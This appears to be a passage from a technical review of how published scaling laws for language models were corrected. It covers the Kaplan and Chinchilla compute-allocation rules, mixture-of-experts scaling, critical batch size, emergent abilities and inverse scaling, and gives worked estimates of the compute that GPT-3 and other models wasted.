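- The measurements: which saved versions of each model they evaluated, on what text and with what measure; any smoothing or interpolation; and whether others can download the models.
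- The fit: the objective, optimizer, optimizer settings and starting values; any runs left out; and how the researchers tested the law.

A complete description would not have prevented every error in this history, because OpenAI disclosed the choices that distorted its exponent and DeepMind's mistake was visible only in its code. Checkers therefore benefit most from the requests for code and raw losses.

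### What survived and what is still disputed

Every check supported rejecting OpenAI's exponent of 0.73. Pearce and Song reaffirmed an exponent of about 0.50 using a separate method. The refits of Chinchilla's runs give 0.51 to 0.57, and the coupled formula implies about 0.55 on Farseer's runs and 0.46 on Meta's. The finding that DeepMind published faulty constants for Approach 3 also stands, since the one challenge to Epoch AI's data failed. The result that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher does not depend on any of these fits.

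The exact exponent relating optimal model size to compute is still unsettled. If two laws with exponents of 0.513 and 0.567 give the same model size at one compute budget, then at a budget a thousand times larger, the second gives a model 1.45 times larger than the first, with about half as many training tokens per parameter.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the exponent. Fits to the same Chinchilla runs give values from 6 to 18 at Chinchilla's budget, and on other datasets the ratio sometimes rises with compute and sometimes falls. Researchers have not yet settled whether model size and data interact strongly enough to require a new formula, or how much off-center grids distorted the exponents that other labs obtained with Approach 2.

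## Corrections to other scaling claims

The Kaplan rule and Chinchilla's third estimate are part of the same dispute over how to divide a training budget. Researchers have also published corrections to four other claims about scale, which concern sparse models, batch size, abilities that appear suddenly, and tasks on which larger models do worse.

### Sparse models and a fixed amount of text

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, has several versions, called experts, of some layers. A small router sends each token to one or a few of these experts, so adding more increases the number of parameters but adds almost no compute per token. The parameters used to process a given token are called active parameters.

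At DeepMind, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, measured how much experts help. They trained 168 models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. Apart from an adjustment for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law for a model with N active parameters and E experts is

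log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

The slope of log L against log E is b + c·log N. The fitted b is negative, because experts lower the loss, but c is positive, so the benefit shrinks as the model grows. The slopes for the best routing method imply that 64 experts lower the loss by about 14 percent at 15 million active parameters and by about 8 percent at 1.3 billion. The benefit reaches zero where log N = −b/c. Clark and colleagues put that point at 937 billion parameters for the best method and 85 and 83 billion for the other two.

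The team acknowledged that these cutoffs are long extrapolations. For the method with a cutoff of 85 billion, changing b by 0.01 would have moved the cutoff to 9 billion. The team also used that method to train one model with about 7 billion active parameters, and it still clearly beat a dense model of the same size.

Every model in the main study trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs would rise with more training, and they gave some evidence for this in an appendix. Training on four times as much text lowered their smallest model's loss by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts. Nineteen of the sparse-model paper's co-authors were also among the 22 who wrote the Chinchilla study, which DeepMind published a month later.

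The correction came mainly from the University of Warsaw and other Polish institutes. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) ran more than 100 experiments, varying the training length from 16 billion to 130 billion tokens and splitting each expert into as many as 16 smaller ones. They sent each token to proportionally more experts, so the number of active parameters stayed the same. They then fitted Chinchilla's formula with an extra term for expert size and used it to calculate the best sparse model for each compute budget. At 10^20 FLOP, this model matched a dense model trained with 20 times the compute, and at 10^25 FLOP the advantage exceeded 40 times.

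Only the first figure is close to the team's data. Their largest sparse models had about 86 million active parameters, and training one on 130 billion tokens takes roughly 10^20 FLOP at most. The 40-fold figure therefore extrapolates to about 100,000 times the compute of their largest runs.

To explain DeepMind's result, Krajewski and colleagues also argue that if training length stays fixed while models grow, sparse and dense models both eventually become so undertrained that the dense one performs better. The constants printed in their paper do not support this. With 130 billion tokens and experts split into eight, the sparse model's predicted loss is 0.46 below the dense model's at 100 million active parameters and 0.31 below at a trillion. The gap narrows as models grow, as DeepMind found, but it never closes.

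The team had changed training length and expert size together, so it was unclear which one mattered. An overlapping team settled this a year later in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), which kept experts at their standard size and varied their number and the training length in over 280 runs. They accept DeepMind's observation that the benefit of experts shrinks with model size at a fixed number of tokens, but find that the compute saved grows with scale when each model trains on its own best number of tokens. Sparse models need more tokens per active parameter, so a fixed number of tokens limits them more as they grow. For 10^20 FLOP, the paper's law recommends a dense model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 9.7 billion tokens, or a model with 32 experts and 669 million active parameters trained on 24.9 billion tokens.

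Later scaling laws for sparse models include a term for data. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six laws, and only DeepMind's lacks one. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites tests on models beyond 50 billion parameters as further evidence that sparse models match or beat dense ones at equal or lower active compute. Krajewski also led those tests, so they are not an independent check.

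### What sets the largest useful batch

OpenAI's batch-size adjustment to its exponent relied on the critical batch size, above which larger batches waste compute. Kaplan and colleagues held that the critical batch size depends only on the loss a model has reached, not directly on its size. They supported this with measurements on two models.

The claim is hard to test because larger models usually train on more text and also reach a lower loss. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of model size from that of data. The team, from Harvard, Berkeley, the University of Hong Kong and Amazon, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Ideally, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. The team defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training takes 20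 percent more steps than this ideal.

The critical batch size grew as model size to the power 0.47 when data grew in proportion to model size, but only to the power 0.087 when every model trained on about 3 billion tokens. For an eightfold increase in size, from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the critical batch size grows 2.6-fold under the first law and 1.2-fold under the second. The team also trained a 302-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, from about a quarter of Chinchilla's recommendation to four times it, and the critical batch size rose with the amount of text.

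Zhang and colleagues' finding is evidence against OpenAI's rule, which implies that a larger model trained on the same text should have a larger critical batch size because it reaches a lower loss. But they did not compare their results directly with OpenAI's formula, and the difference is modest over this range. Using losses estimated from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, OpenAI's rule predicts that the critical batch size will increase roughly 1.7-fold, compared with the 1.2-fold increase that Zhang's team found.

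In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, questioned how OpenAI had estimated the critical batch size. OpenAI's method relies on the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradient varies from one training example to another. The link between this measure and the critical batch size assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used to train language models, and a loss surface that curves equally in every direction.

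Merrill's team measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, the institute's open models. They restarted training from checkpoints saved at different points, trying several batch sizes from each and scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 17 million tokens, with a similar pattern for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

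Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that doubled twice during the run. It ended with a loss of 2.543 and took 43 percent fewer steps than a run that kept the small batch, which ended at 2.549. A third run used the largest batch throughout, took 75 percent fewer steps and ended at 2.551. These differences are smaller than the 0.01 the team had treated as noise, so the experiment shows that large batches do little harm to the loss, but it hardly shows that a gradual increase is necessary. The small-batch run was best at predicting the text of correct answers to standard test questions.

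Most later work finds that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, reports that it follows a power law in the number of tokens and does not depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* adopted Zhang's rule for its scaling experiments. The rule gives critical batches of about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

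The optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss, is a separate quantity, and what it depends on is less settled. Bergsma's team finds that it too depends only on the amount of data, but *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites work that also ties it to model size. The tuning runs by Porian's team cannot settle the question because they all increased model size and data in proportion.

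### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, written mostly by Google researchers, calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, then improve sharply. The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

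In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two others at Stanford University argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes the argument, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump, while the loss or the probability of each token changes smoothly with scale. Three of the original paper's 16 authors were, like Schaeffer's group, at Stanford.

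If a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 70 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 80 percent | 10.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 34.9 percent |

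If each row is a larger model, the left column rises steadily and the right column seems to rise sharply near the end. On a 100-question test, the first two models would most likely both score zero, so a researcher would see no progress between them.

The argument weakens the claim that jumps in ability can't be predicted from small models, since a forecaster could track the probability of each token instead of scoring whole answers. The jump in whole-answer accuracy is still real, and it matters because someone who needs a working program or a correct sum gets little value from a model that gets only most of the tokens right.

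A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not others. Some of the evidence comes from training the same model several times from different random starting points, which can produce two groups of results, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs then rises gradually with scale, even though no single model improves gradually. The survey also cites abrupt reorganizations inside the networks. Metric choice therefore explains part of the original finding, and how much it explains depends on the task.

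### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Google researchers tested eleven of the prize tasks on larger models and reported in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) that performance on six of them fell at first and then recovered as the models grew. The downward trend on those six tasks was real over the sizes the contest covered but did not continue in larger models.

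The researchers' explanation is that some tasks contain an easier task as a distraction. A small model can do neither the easier task nor the intended one, a medium-sized model does the easier task and gets the wrong answer, and a large model can do the intended task.

The prompt also affected the results. When the Google team added a single worked example, scaling became U-shaped or flat on every task that had shown inverse scaling. When the examples also included intermediate reasoning, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks improved steadily with model size. The team lists the need to write these examples by hand for each task as a limitation.

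The contest's organizers accepted the reversals in their own paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), and described two groups of their tasks as consistent with a U-shape. They expect one problem to persist, prompt injection, in which the text a model has to process contains an instruction it should ignore. Performance on this task first improved with size and then got worse. Researchers who tested only small models would have concluded that scale solves the problem, so testing too narrow a range of sizes can make a trend look either better or worse than it is.

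### How the faults compare

The next table puts these four cases beside the two from the Chinchilla dispute.

| Claim | Type of fault | Type of corrector | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | Incomplete count of compute; warmup held fixed | Rival lab, then university and industry researchers who found the causes | Large models should stop training before their loss levels off |
| Chinchilla's Approach 3 | Coding mistake in the fit | Research institute, with an explanation from the original authors | Model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate |
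| Sparse models lose their advantage | Training length held fixed | Universities and research institutes | The advantage shrinks if the amount of text stays fixed |
| Critical batch size depends only on loss | Model size and data not separated; indirect measurement | Universities, a nonprofit institute and a chip company | Larger batches become useful as training proceeds |
| Abilities appear suddenly | Choice of metric | University | All-or-nothing scores do jump, and some other thresholds remain |
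| Larger models do worse on some tasks | Range of sizes too narrow | Outside lab with larger models | Prompt injection gets worse in larger models |

The Kaplan error resembles the sparse-model and batch-size cases. In all three, researchers held a variable fixed or let two variables change together, and the effect of doing so depended on scale. The measurements fit a smooth curve that was valid only for the conditions of the experiment. Clark's team named the variable it had held fixed and predicted the direction of the error, but its headline cutoffs still depended on that choice.

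The other four cases include no coding mistake like Chinchilla's, but this does not mean such mistakes are rare. The corrections to the sparse-model and batch-size claims came from new training runs, which can contradict an old result without revealing an error in the code behind it. This report also includes all six cases because someone published a correction, so they cannot be used to estimate how often scaling claims are wrong.

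The type of fault affects who can find it. The Warsaw team needed only small models to show that training length matters, because the effect was visible at that scale. Exposing a wrong choice of metric may require no training if the models' answers or probabilities are available. But when a claim fails only beyond the largest model tested, as several of the prize results did, the checker needs access to a larger one.

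## Measuring how long each error lasted

How long a published error lasts depends on which two dates are compared. Four dates matter for each error:

- Publication is when the claim became public.
- The first public warning is the earliest published sign that the claim conflicts with other evidence, even if the people who published the sign explained it away.
- Correction is when someone publishes a result that contradicts the claim and offers a better one.
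- Explanation is when someone publishes a tested account of what caused the error.

OpenAI published the Kaplan rule in January 2020. DeepMind corrected it 26 months later, but nobody explained the error until June 2024, 53 months after publication. The correction was enough for a lab that only wanted to know what to train, but a researcher designing a new scaling study needed the explanation, which took about twice as long. Chinchilla's Approach 3 took 25 months to correct, but the explanation followed within days.

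The table uses the month in which each preprint first appeared.

| Claim | Published | First public warning | Corrected | Explained | Months to correction | Months to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | Jan 2020 | Jan 2020 | Mar 2022 | Jun 2024 | 26 | 53 |
| Critical batch size depends only on loss | Jan 2020 | Unknown | Oct 2024 | Open | 57 | Open |
| Sparse models lose their advantage | Feb 2022 | Feb 2022 | Feb 2024 | Feb 2025 | 24 | 36 |
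| Chinchilla's Approach 3 constants | Mar 2022 | Mar 2022 | Apr 2024 | Apr 2024 | 25 | 25 |
| Chinchilla's parameter counts | Mar 2022 | Unknown | Sep 2025 | Open | 42 | Open |
| Approach 2's parabolas find the optimum | Mar 2022 | Unknown | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 | 48 | 48 |
| Abilities appear suddenly | Jun 2022 | Jun 2022 | Apr 2023 | Apr 2023 | 10 | 10 |

Counting in whole months can misstate an error's duration by several weeks. DeepMind posted the Chinchilla paper on March 29, 2022, and Besiroglu and colleagues posted their refit on April 15, 2024, so the Approach 3 error lasted about 24 and a half months.

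Some entries required judgment. The correction to the claim that abilities appear suddenly was only partial, and the original paper had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. In May 2025, Merrill's team gave reasons to distrust the measurement method behind OpenAI's batch-size claim, but nobody has shown that the method produced the wrong rule. Schaeffer and colleagues found a formula that reproduces most of DeepMind's parameter counts, but this does not establish how DeepMind calculated them.

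Three of the errors come from the Chinchilla paper, and they lasted 25, 42 and 48 months. From the time it was published, the paper's graph, table of model designs and loss formula gave other researchers nearly all they needed to find these errors. Most of these delays therefore reflect how long it took for someone to try, rather than how long the work took or when it became possible.

### The warning in OpenAI's own paper

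When Kaplan and colleagues published their rule, they also showed that two of their scaling laws contradict each other at large compute budgets.

One law gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, which falls as compute to the power 0.050. The other gives the lowest loss for a given amount of text, however large the model and however long it trains, and it falls as the number of tokens to the power 0.095. The rule for dividing compute connects the two, because it also fixes how many tokens a run processes. With C in petaflop/s-days, adjusted for batch size as before, that number is

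D ≈ 40 billion × C^0.26

A run cannot learn from more text than it processes, so the law for text sets a floor on the loss it can reach. The rule adds text slowly as compute grows, so this floor falls with an exponent of only 0.095 × 0.26, or about 0.025. The loss predicted by the law for compute falls with twice that exponent, so it must eventually drop below the floor. The next table shows the loss under both laws, using the paper's rounded constants.

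| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens under the Kaplan rule | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss possible with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 240 billion | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 800 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the rule predicts a loss that is impossible under the paper's other law. With these constants, the two cross near 100,000 petaflop/s-days, the top of the paper's range of 1,000 to 100,000.

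They thought the most obvious reading was that their laws break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing has learned everything reliable that text contains, with a loss of about 1.7 per token. Neither reading implies that the rule was already wrong for the models they had trained.

In hindsight, the contradiction came from the rule for how tokens grow with compute. If tokens grew as compute to the power 0.5, as under the Chinchilla rule, the floor would fall as compute to the power 0.0475, almost as fast as the predicted loss. With the other constants unchanged, the two lines would not cross at any budget a lab could reach. But a reader in 2020 could not have known which law was wrong.

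### How readers in 2020 understood it

OpenAI returned to the problem in October 2020, when Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models that generate small images (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). They pointed out that the laws must cross somewhere, because they are straight lines with different slopes on a logarithmic plot. They also showed that changing the size exponent by 5 percent in either direction moved the projected crossing a long way, so its location was uncertain.

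They said they were not certain how to resolve the contradiction, but they offered a hypothesis. Larger models learn more from each token the first time they see it, so a large enough model might learn nearly everything from a single pass through its text, and a second pass would add nothing. Its loss during training would then follow the law for limited text, and only more text could lower it further.

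OpenAI's researchers wrote that the balance between model size and data "may eventually change", and that the trends for overfitting might set the new balance. The 2020 paper had already found that, to avoid overfitting, data (D) should grow as model size (N) to the power 0.74. Since compute is proportional to N × D, compute would then grow as N^1.74, and the best model size would grow as compute to the power 1/1.74, or 0.57. That is much closer to Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.5 than to the 2020 paper's 0.73. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have derived a better rule with a short calculation, though they expected it to apply only to larger models.

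The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had already pointed out the contradiction, found this hypothesis persuasive and argued that the full-size GPT-3 had roughly reached the turning point, after which labs would have to put less of their added compute into model size and more into data. This was the right direction, 17 months before the Chinchilla paper. But nostalgebraist also thought that little usable text remained. OpenAI's copy of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, held 410 billion tokens, only about a third more than GPT-3 had trained on. Nostalgebraist therefore concluded that training on text alone would not stay productive much beyond GPT-3, not that GPT-3 was too large for the compute used to train it.

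Both readings treated the rule as still correct and the problem as a future change to it, so they gave nobody a reason to measure the exponent again. The published evidence also seemed to support the rule. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from straight lines in their data, and Henighan and colleagues reported similar exponents, between 0.64 and 0.75, for images, video and mathematics. But the second study had the same counting and warmup problems as the first.

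The point where the two laws cross also seemed far away, which made the warning easier to set aside. But GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months after the Kaplan rule, used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, already within the paper's range for the crossing. Even readers who took the warning seriously could not have corrected the rule by studying the two laws more closely. The correction required new training runs that divided compute differently, which DeepMind published.

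### Use after correction

A correction does not immediately end an error's influence. Google described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in April 2022, days after the Chinchilla paper appeared, so it must have trained the model earlier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives PaLM's ratio as 1.44 tokens per parameter and cites this and GPT-3's similar ratio as evidence that labs were training close to the Kaplan rule.

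PaLM matched OpenAI's scaling law only loosely. At PaLM's compute budget, the coefficients OpenAI tabulated give about 1.4 trillion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. PaLM's ratio was seven times that, but still only a fourteenth of Chinchilla's.

Other researchers copied DeepMind's faulty Approach 3 constants into their own calculations. Epoch AI's summary of the refit lists several cases.

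*chinchilla's wild implications*, a widely read essay that nostalgebraist posted in July 2022, used the constants to argue that labs might run out of text. With the rounded constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, the model's loss includes a penalty of 0.163 for limited data and 0.083 for limited size, so data looks like twice as large a problem. With Epoch AI's constants, the penalties are nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.081. The essay's concern about the supply of text still holds, but the faulty constants exaggerated how much a shortage would raise the loss.

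In September 2023, 18 months after the Chinchilla paper, Faiz and colleagues published *LLMCarbon*, a method for estimating a language model's carbon emissions before anyone trains it. It covers emissions from both making and running the hardware, and one purpose is to help cloud providers weigh a lower loss against higher emissions. The method uses DeepMind's constants to predict the loss. An error in them would change the improvement a provider expects from a given training run, but not the run's estimated emissions.

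The dependence was more serious for *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which came out about three months before the refit. Sardana and colleagues asked how far past the compute-optimal point a lab should train a smaller model to save on running costs, and the answer depends directly on the formula that Epoch AI corrected. According to Epoch AI, Sardana's team did no training runs of its own to fit the constants.

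Suppose a lab wants Chinchilla's loss from a model half the size, with 35 billion parameters. DeepMind's unrounded constants imply training on 2.6 trillion tokens, which takes 8 percent less compute than training Chinchilla did. The smaller model would also take less compute to run, so the lab would face no trade-off. Epoch AI's constants imply 3.6 trillion tokens and 30 percent more training compute than Chinchilla, which the lab would have to make up through the compute it saves running the smaller model.

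Corrêa and colleagues used the constants to choose the size and training length of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. Epoch AI's own researchers had used them at least three times: to weigh the compute used to train a model against the compute used to run it, to predict benchmark scores, and to put an upper bound on the compute needed for a model that could replace human researchers.

That last calculation fed into forecasts of when such models will arrive. According to an automatically generated summary of Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explainer on Epoch AI's forecasting model, correcting the constants makes the forecast dates earlier. This is consistent with the compute requirements. Under optimal training, a tenfold cut in the part of the loss above the floor takes about 2.9 million times the compute with DeepMind's constants and about 400,000 times with Epoch AI's.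 The error in the constants had therefore made the forecast dates too late, although the forecast also depends on assumptions far less certain than these constants.

Neither original paper appears to carry a correction note. The abstract of Kaplan and colleagues' preprint still recommends "training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data". The Chinchilla preprint also seems unchanged since March 2022, with the faulty constants still in its text. Someone who reads only that paper won't find Borgeaud's acknowledgment of the bug or the explanation of it. Authors can revise a preprint at any time, and Sardana's team did so at least once after the refit, since a later version of its paper cites Porian and colleagues' work of June 2024.

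Anyone who wants to reuse a published constant has to look for corrections in later papers that cite the original. The original may carry no correction notice, and a more recent paper may have copied the wrong number.

### Errors that nobody has found

The seven errors in the first table took an average of 33 months to correct. This average almost certainly understates how long errors in scaling laws last, because the table includes only errors that someone has found. For example, the Chinchilla paper had been public for 55 months by October 2026, so the average omits any error in it that will take 80 months to find.

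Counting only the errors already found can greatly understate how long errors last. Suppose errors last 60 months on average and each has the same chance of being discovered every month. After 55 months, 40 percent would still be hidden, and those already found would have lasted only 23 months on average.

The explanation column shows the same bias, which can be partly measured here. The five errors with a known cause took an average of 34 months to explain. Two others are still unexplained, after 81 months for the batch-size claim and 55 for the parameter counts. Counting those two at their present age raises the average to 44 months, which is a minimum because neither has been explained yet. Undiscovered errors cannot be counted this way because nobody knows how many there are or when they began.

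The sample is also biased towards famous papers. Researchers have strong reasons to recheck a law that many labs use, and Epoch AI had used DeepMind's constants in its own work before testing them. An error in a less influential scaling law could last much longer before anyone refits it. A fair estimate of how long errors last would require choosing a set of published laws before anyone knew which were wrong, then testing them all. Until then, years without a challenge are weak evidence that a scaling law is right, unless someone has tried to reproduce it in that time.

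## Calculating the compute an error wastes

A lab that follows a wrong scaling law trains a model of the wrong size and wastes part of its compute budget. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech's team measures this waste as deadweight compute loss, the part of the budget that the lab could have saved by reaching the same loss with the optimal split between model size and data. The term comes from economics, where a deadweight loss is value that a distorted price destroys.

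The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the model's actual parameters and tokens into a loss formula to get its predicted loss.
2. Find the smaller budget at which the optimal split would reach the same loss.
3. Subtract the smaller budget from the actual one.

The figures for GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were calculated for this report from published constants and model sizes, so nobody has reviewed them. They use DeepMind's loss formula with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, except where another set is named.

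### GPT-3 step by step

OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Its predicted loss is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(1.75 × 10^11)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(3 × 10^11)^0.3658

L = 1.8172 + 0.0593 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.009

The penalty for limited data, 0.1321, is more than twice the penalty for limited model size. With an optimal split of compute, the two penalties would be nearly equal, because α and β are nearly equal.

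For the second step, substitute the optimal N and D into the loss formula. The lowest loss possible with a budget C is then

L_opt(C) = E + K·(C/6)^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where K is a constant and γ is 0.1783. For GPT-3's budget, the best model has 53 billion parameters and trains on 990 billion tokens. Its loss is 0.1751 above the floor E, while GPT-3's is 0.1913 above it, or 1.0927 times as much. An optimal split could therefore match GPT-3 with a budget smaller by a factor of 1.0927^(1/0.1783), or 1.64. That budget is 1.92 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train 41 billion parameters on 777 billion tokens.

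The difference between the two budgets is 1.23 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-3's split wasted 39 percent of its compute.

A shortcut gives the same answer. If r is the model's actual size divided by the best size for its budget, and C_eq is the smaller budget from the second step, then

C_eq/C = ((β·r^(−α) + α·r^β)/(α+β))^(−1/γ)

The share of compute wasted therefore depends only on r and the two exponents. Training a model at twice or half the best size wastes about 16 percent of the compute.

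### Three models from before the correction

| Model | Best size for its budget | Times too large | Cheapest way to the same loss | Compute lost (FLOP) | Share of budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53 billion | 3.3 | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | 39% |
| Gopher | 67 billion | 4.2 | 47 billion parameters, 0.89 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 89 billion | 6.0 | 51 billion parameters, 0.95 trillion tokens | 5.7 × 10^23 | 66% |

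Together, the three training runs wasted about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train Chinchilla one and a half times. Chinchilla's own run wasted less than 0.1 percent of its training compute by this formula.

Megatron-Turing NLG used 70 percent more compute than Gopher, but its predicted loss is only 0.005 lower. With optimal splits between parameters and training tokens, a lab could have made the same improvement using 16 percent more compute.

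The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods. Megatron-Turing NLG's developers reported a loss of 1.85 where the formula predicts 1.99, but the two numbers aren't comparable because the text and tokenizer differed. The percentages measure only the effect of how compute was split between model size and data, on the assumption that each lab's loss responds to both as DeepMind's did. They are also extrapolations, since GPT-3's budget is about 100 times the largest fixed budget in DeepMind's study.

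Following the Kaplan rule wouldn't have wasted exactly these amounts either. For GPT-3's budget, OpenAI's own coefficients give a 310-billion-parameter model, which would have wasted about 65 percent of the compute. OpenAI avoided much of that loss by building a smaller model.

A better split would also have required more text. The 777 billion tokens in the GPT-3 calculation are almost twice what OpenAI's copy of Common Crawl held, so OpenAI would have had to collect more text or repeat some of what it had. Deadweight compute loss excludes both the cost of collecting text and the lower value of repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their rule required far more data than labs were using, and that building datasets would matter as much as engineering larger models.

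### The constants change the answer

The error in Chinchilla's third estimate would have exaggerated how much compute GPT-3 wasted. With DeepMind's original unrounded constants, the best model for GPT-3's compute budget has 31 billion parameters instead of 53 billion, and the wasted share of that budget rises from 39 to 58 percent.

The corrected constants are uncertain too. Those that Czech's team got from 217 of the reconstructed runs imply much less waste.

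| Model | Epoch AI refit | DeepMind's unrounded constants | Czech's team, 217 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 39% | 58% | 17% |
| Gopher | 50% | 68% | 28% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 66% | 79% | 46% |
| Chinchilla | under 0.1% | 9% | 13% |

All three sets of constants rank the models in the same order, with Chinchilla wasting the least compute and Megatron-Turing NLG the most, but the amounts differ. Under the 217-run fit, GPT-3 was about twice the best size for its budget and Chinchilla was a little over half the best size for its own, so they wasted similar shares of their compute. A single percentage for GPT-3 is therefore incomplete without the constants used to calculate it.

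Published estimates of wasted compute are mostly higher than those calculated with Epoch AI's constants. One estimate from before Epoch AI's refit was that GPT-3's loss could have been reached with a third of the compute, which means 67 percent was wasted. It put the smaller budget at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, for a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. The rounded constants in the Chinchilla paper's text reproduce those numbers almost exactly. The unrounded constants give a 2.4-fold saving, and Epoch AI's refit gives a 1.6-fold saving. Much of the estimated threefold saving therefore came from the optimizer error and the rounding.

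*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that moving from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four for the large models of its time. It puts the factor at 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and at 4 at the scale of Google's PaLM. For PaLM as Google built it, DeepMind's rounded constants give a factor of 3.6 and Epoch AI's give 1.7. The paper came out a month before Epoch AI's refit, so it may have used DeepMind's faulty constants.

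A later estimate appears to have the same problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute a 3.7-fold gain to the switch from OpenAI's scaling rule to DeepMind's, at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. OpenAI's tabulated coefficients, applied to that whole budget without the batch-size adjustment, give a model of about 50 billion parameters. Comparing this model with the optimum under DeepMind's rounded constants gives a gain of 3.7, while using Epoch AI's constants gives 2.4. The match with the published figure could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the faulty constants were still inflating estimates more than a year after the correction.

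### How the waste grows with scale

The optimal model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73 under the Kaplan rule, but to the power of 0.51 under Epoch AI's refit. With every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio of the Kaplan rule's model size to the refit's therefore grows by a factor of about 1.65, making Kaplan models increasingly oversized.

The next table starts from GPT-3 as OpenAI built it and applies the 0.73 exponent in both directions.

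| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the Kaplan rule | Best number of parameters | Share of budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 14 billion | 9 billion | 7% |
| 3.15 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 175 billion | 53 billion | 39% |
| 10^25 | 2.2 trillion | 310 billion | 72% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 38 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 91% |

The two rules agree at about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, close to what the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling study would have used on its full schedule. Below GPT-3's scale the waste shrinks quickly, so a lab comparing the rules at 10^22 FLOP would have had only 7 percent waste to detect. Gundlach's team finds the same pattern and warns that any improvement that grows with scale can look modest in small tests, so a lab may have to use a lot of compute before it can recognize one.

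PaLM, which predates the correction, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The last two rows therefore describe waste that the correction may have prevented.

The last row is the least reliable. Its budget is about 170,000 times the largest fixed budget in DeepMind's study, and its model is more than 2,000 times larger than any that DeepMind trained for the fit. The model would train on only 0.06 tokens per parameter. The five runs that Besiroglu's team left out of its main fit all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. If models trained on so few tokens per parameter generally do worse than the formula predicts, the true waste would be greater, but nobody knows why those five runs went badly.

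The table also assumes that labs would have kept following the rule. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar assumption and caution that it is unclear which recipe many developers used. They estimate that the gain stays below tenfold across much of the range of compute in use, while the 91 percent in the last row corresponds to a gain of nearly twelvefold.

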